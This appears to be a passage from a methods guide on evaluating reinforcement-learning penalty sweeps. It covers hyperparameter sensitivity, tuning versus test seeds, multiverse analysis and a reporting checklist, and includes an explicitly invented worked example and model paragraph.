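Experimenters sometimes want to summarise a whole sweep in one number. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* proposes one for learning settings. Let Γ(e, h) be the algorithm's score in environment e with hyperparameters h. The sensitivity is

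Φ = average over e of [max over h of Γ(e, h)] − max over h of [average over e of Γ(e, h)].

The first term is the algorithm's average score when the experimenter tunes it separately for each environment. The second is its average score with the single setting that works best across all of them. The difference is how much the average score drops without separate tuning.

To compare environments with different reward scales, the paper subtracts the 5th percentile of all scores in an environment from each score, then divides by the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles. It applied the measure to versions of proximal policy optimisation, using more than 4.3 million runs. The versions with higher tuned scores were also more sensitive, so part of their advantage came from tuning.

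In a penalty sweep, each fine can take the place of an environment. Suppose the score is the share of runs that end in mutual cooperation:

| | Fine of 1.5 | Fine of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Learning rate of 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Tuning the learning rate for each fine gives an average of (0.7 + 1.0)/2 = 0.85. The best single learning rate, 0.20, averages 0.75. The sensitivity is therefore 0.10, a modest loss.

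Φ measures the need for retuning, so it can be zero for a setting that has a large effect. Swapping the roles to compute Φ for the fine shows this. The larger fine, 2.5, is best for both learning rates, so tuning the fine separately for each gives the same average as using 2.5 throughout, and Φ is zero. Yet the larger fine raises the slow learners' cooperation from 20% to 100%. The difference between cells or a Sobol index is the right summary of the fine's effect.

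The score also has to change, because percentile scaling would stretch the difference between 98% and 100% cooperation across the whole scale at a fine where nearly every setting succeeds. The share of cooperative runs already lies between 0 and 1, so it needs no rescaling. If the designer chooses the fine, the score should also subtract the reward that agents lose to penalties. Otherwise, the largest fine may score best merely because the score ignores those losses. The first term of Φ picks the best setting separately in each environment, so it benefits from lucky runs more often than the second term does. With few seeds, Φ therefore tends to be positive even when the settings make no difference.

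### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Selection by luck can be a large effect. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned a learner on Acrobot, a standard control task, using one or more seeds, and then tested the winning settings on ten others. Lower scores are better:

| Tuning method | Tuning seeds | Score on tuning seeds | Score on test seeds |
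|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB, an evolutionary search | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |

DEHB looks like the better method on its tuning seeds, but it was much worse on new seeds. More tuning seeds helped random search here but did not solve the problem for DEHB, so separate test seeds are still needed. Patterson and colleagues found a similar bias when they repeated one tuning experiment 1,000 times with a deep Q-network. About 96% of the repetitions overstated the average performance of the setting that came out best.

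An experimenter who selects a fine from a sweep, as Schmid and colleagues did, should therefore state which seeds they used to select it and which they used for the published result. Eimer and colleagues also recommend giving every method the same tuning budget, since a baseline with fewer tuning attempts has fewer chances to score well by chance.

Fresh runs give a fair estimate for the chosen fine, but they don't show that it is the best one. Patterson and colleagues suggest repeating the whole selection process, which an experimenter can approximate by resampling the recorded runs. If fines of 2.1 and 2.5 each come out best in about half of the repetitions, the sweep doesn't show which is better.

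### Choices that should not matter

A sweep varies the constants that a claim is about. The claim usually also depends on choices that nobody mentions in it, such as the length of training, the cutoff for a cooperative run, or whether to leave out runs that never settled. Multiverse analysis repeats the study with every reasonable combination of such choices. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe four steps:

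1. List the decisions that could have gone differently.
2. Find legitimate alternatives for each.
3. Remove combinations that make no sense.
4. Run the analysis for every combination that remains.

One way to show the results is a specification curve, which plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks underneath which choices produced each one. For the claim that raising the fine from 1.1 to 2.1 increases cooperation, each point would be the change in cooperation under one combination of choices. If cooperation fell only in runs with short training, the curve would show that.

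Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, used the approach to examine conflicting earlier findings about which of two methods for training neural networks performs better, Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Across 96 combinations of two settings, SGD performed better over a wide range of learning rates, and Adam performed better below about 0.001. The learning rate explained almost all of the difference, and the other setting, which researchers in earlier replications had considered decisive, explained almost none.

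These frequencies, like Sobol indices, depend on which combinations the researchers included, so they should not be read as probabilities. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, warn that the most frequent estimate in a multiverse is not more likely to be correct than the others. In Tang and colleagues' grid, 185 of 225 cells (82%) reached full cooperation. If the grid had stopped at a fine of 0.3, the figure would have been 20 of 60 (33%) with the same agents.

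Linde, Sun and Chan also recount a dispute over a political science study with 3.6 billion combinations, which appeared to show that results in the field were fragile. A critic objected that many combinations violated basic statistical assumptions, and removing most of the unjustified combinations made the estimates more stable. A penalty sweep has the same weakness if it includes learning rates at which no agent learns anything, but dropping failed runs without reporting them is no better. In a second experiment, Bell and colleagues state that 9 of 224 trials failed to converge and that 115 more missed the required training accuracy, so readers can judge the exclusions.

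### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Claim | What the evidence has to include | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is possible at this fine | One run with lasting cooperation that others can reproduce | A brief rise during training |
| A larger fine means more cooperation | Several fines across the stated range, with the same trend at every learning setting tested | No fine compared with one large fine |
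| There is a threshold | Closely spaced fines, many seeds on both sides, different starting policies and a check with longer training | An average that crosses 50% at one tested value |
| One method is more robust than another | The same ranges, tuning budget and test seeds for both | One method tuned at every fine, the other left at its defaults |
| The result will hold outside the simulation | Tests outside it, with other environments, learners or people | More runs of the same simulation |

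A single case is enough to prove the first claim. Bell and colleagues call this "proof by existence" and note that it reveals little about what happens in general. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) reports a pair of agents that learned to cooperate using a method that anticipates the opponent's learning. Four other runs with the same settings but different seeds failed. One success in five shows that the method can work, but the Wilson interval for its success rate is 0.04 to 0.62.

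The second claim fails if the effect reverses anywhere in the stated range. In Zhao and colleagues' population, a high fine produced more cooperation than no punishment, while a moderate fine with a high punishment cost produced far less. An experimenter who compared only no punishment and the high fine would have reported a steady benefit.

A claim that a method is robust covers a whole range of fines, so a higher score at one fine can't establish it. A useful graph plots each method's tuned score against its sensitivity Φ. A method with a higher score and a lower Φ is better on both counts. If both are higher, the choice depends on how much tuning the method's users can do.

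No sweep can establish the last claim by itself. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes benchmark environments as stylised approximations of the settings where agents are deployed, and warns that algorithms can settle on poor behaviour without any sign of a problem. Even the direction of an effect may not carry over. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models with earlier human results over 100 rounds. People cooperated more with a fixed partner than with changing partners, whereas the models cooperated slightly less with a fixed partner.

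Schaefer's high correlation is between the share of Q-learners with cooperative strategies and the share of people who cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. It shows only that roughly the same games favour cooperation in both groups.

### Two objections

Good evidence takes many runs, and a small budget does not justify reporting only five seeds. Patterson and colleagues compare this to a laboratory that can afford only one rat, which should choose a different experiment rather than publish a study of one rat. This standard is easier to meet in penalty sweeps on matrix games, which take little compute to simulate. An experimenter whose environment needs much more compute can test fewer penalty constants, or claim only that cooperation is possible.

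Some checks take very little computation because they reuse existing training runs. For example, three cutoffs for a cooperative run, two lengths for the final measurement window and two ways of treating unsettled runs give 12 analyses of the same runs. Where new runs are necessary, Linde, Sun and colleagues recommend a small multiverse analysis of the most important choices. Bell and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results and used it to decide which combinations to run next. This reduces the number of runs but makes the map depend on the model.

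The other objection is that an experimenter can pick the range to suit the claim. A range of high fines makes a method look robust, and a range that includes absurd learning rates makes a competitor look fragile. Experimenters have less room to do this if they calculate the range from the payoffs before the first run, or if they preregister the plan by filing a public record of it in advance. Linde, Sun and colleagues want researchers to preregister even a small multiverse, because deciding which choices are important is also a choice.

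Preregistering a range doesn't make it a good one, and *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) notes that a single preregistered analysis covers only one combination of the possible choices. The best protection is to publish the result of every run. A reader who thinks fines above 2 are unrealistic can then exclude those results and check whether the conclusion still holds.

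### A checklist and a model paragraph

A report on a penalty sweep should give:

1. The full payoff table, the formula for every penalty, and who pays and receives it.
2. Each fine divided by T − R, and the thresholds calculated in advance.
3. The learning algorithm with all its settings, including initial values, exploration and memory.
4. The range of every constant, the reason for it, and whether the experimenter chose it before seeing results.
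5. The number of independent training runs per cell, and which seeds served for tuning and which for testing.
6. The rule for stopping, and the number of runs that crashed or never settled.
7. The definition of each outcome class, the number of runs in each, and a plot of the individual runs.
8. The payoff gap in each run, and game payoffs listed separately from fines, punishment costs and bonuses.
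9. An interval for every share and average, with the method used to calculate it.
10. Any threshold as a range, with its definition and the starting policies.
11. The choices that changed the conclusion when the experimenter varied them.
12. The code and the result of every run.

The paragraph below reports the invented sweep from the table of fines above. Its settings and additional checks are invented too.

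> Pairs of Q-learners (α = 0.1, γ = 0.6, one round of memory, all Q-values starting at zero) played the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an outside fine on every defection. We ran 20 new seeds at each of six preregistered fines from 0.9 to 2.5, or 0.45 to 1.25 times the gain from exploiting a cooperator. All 120 runs settled. At a fine of 0.9, 2 of 20 runs ended in mutual cooperation (95% Wilson interval 0.03 to 0.30), compared with 8 of 20 at 1.5 (0.22 to 0.61) and 18 of 20 at 2.1 (0.70 to 0.97). At 1.5, the average cooperation rate was 70%, but ten runs ended in one-sided exploitation with a payoff gap of 5.0 before fines. Average total reward was 5.3 before fines and 4.4 after them. The fine at which half of all runs reach mutual cooperation lies between 1.1 and 2.1. With a learning rate of 0.05, it lay between 1.5 and 2.5. Doubling the training time changed the outcome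 class of 3 runs. We tested one game, one type of learner and one set of initial values, and we have no estimate of the threshold for other games, learners or initial values.
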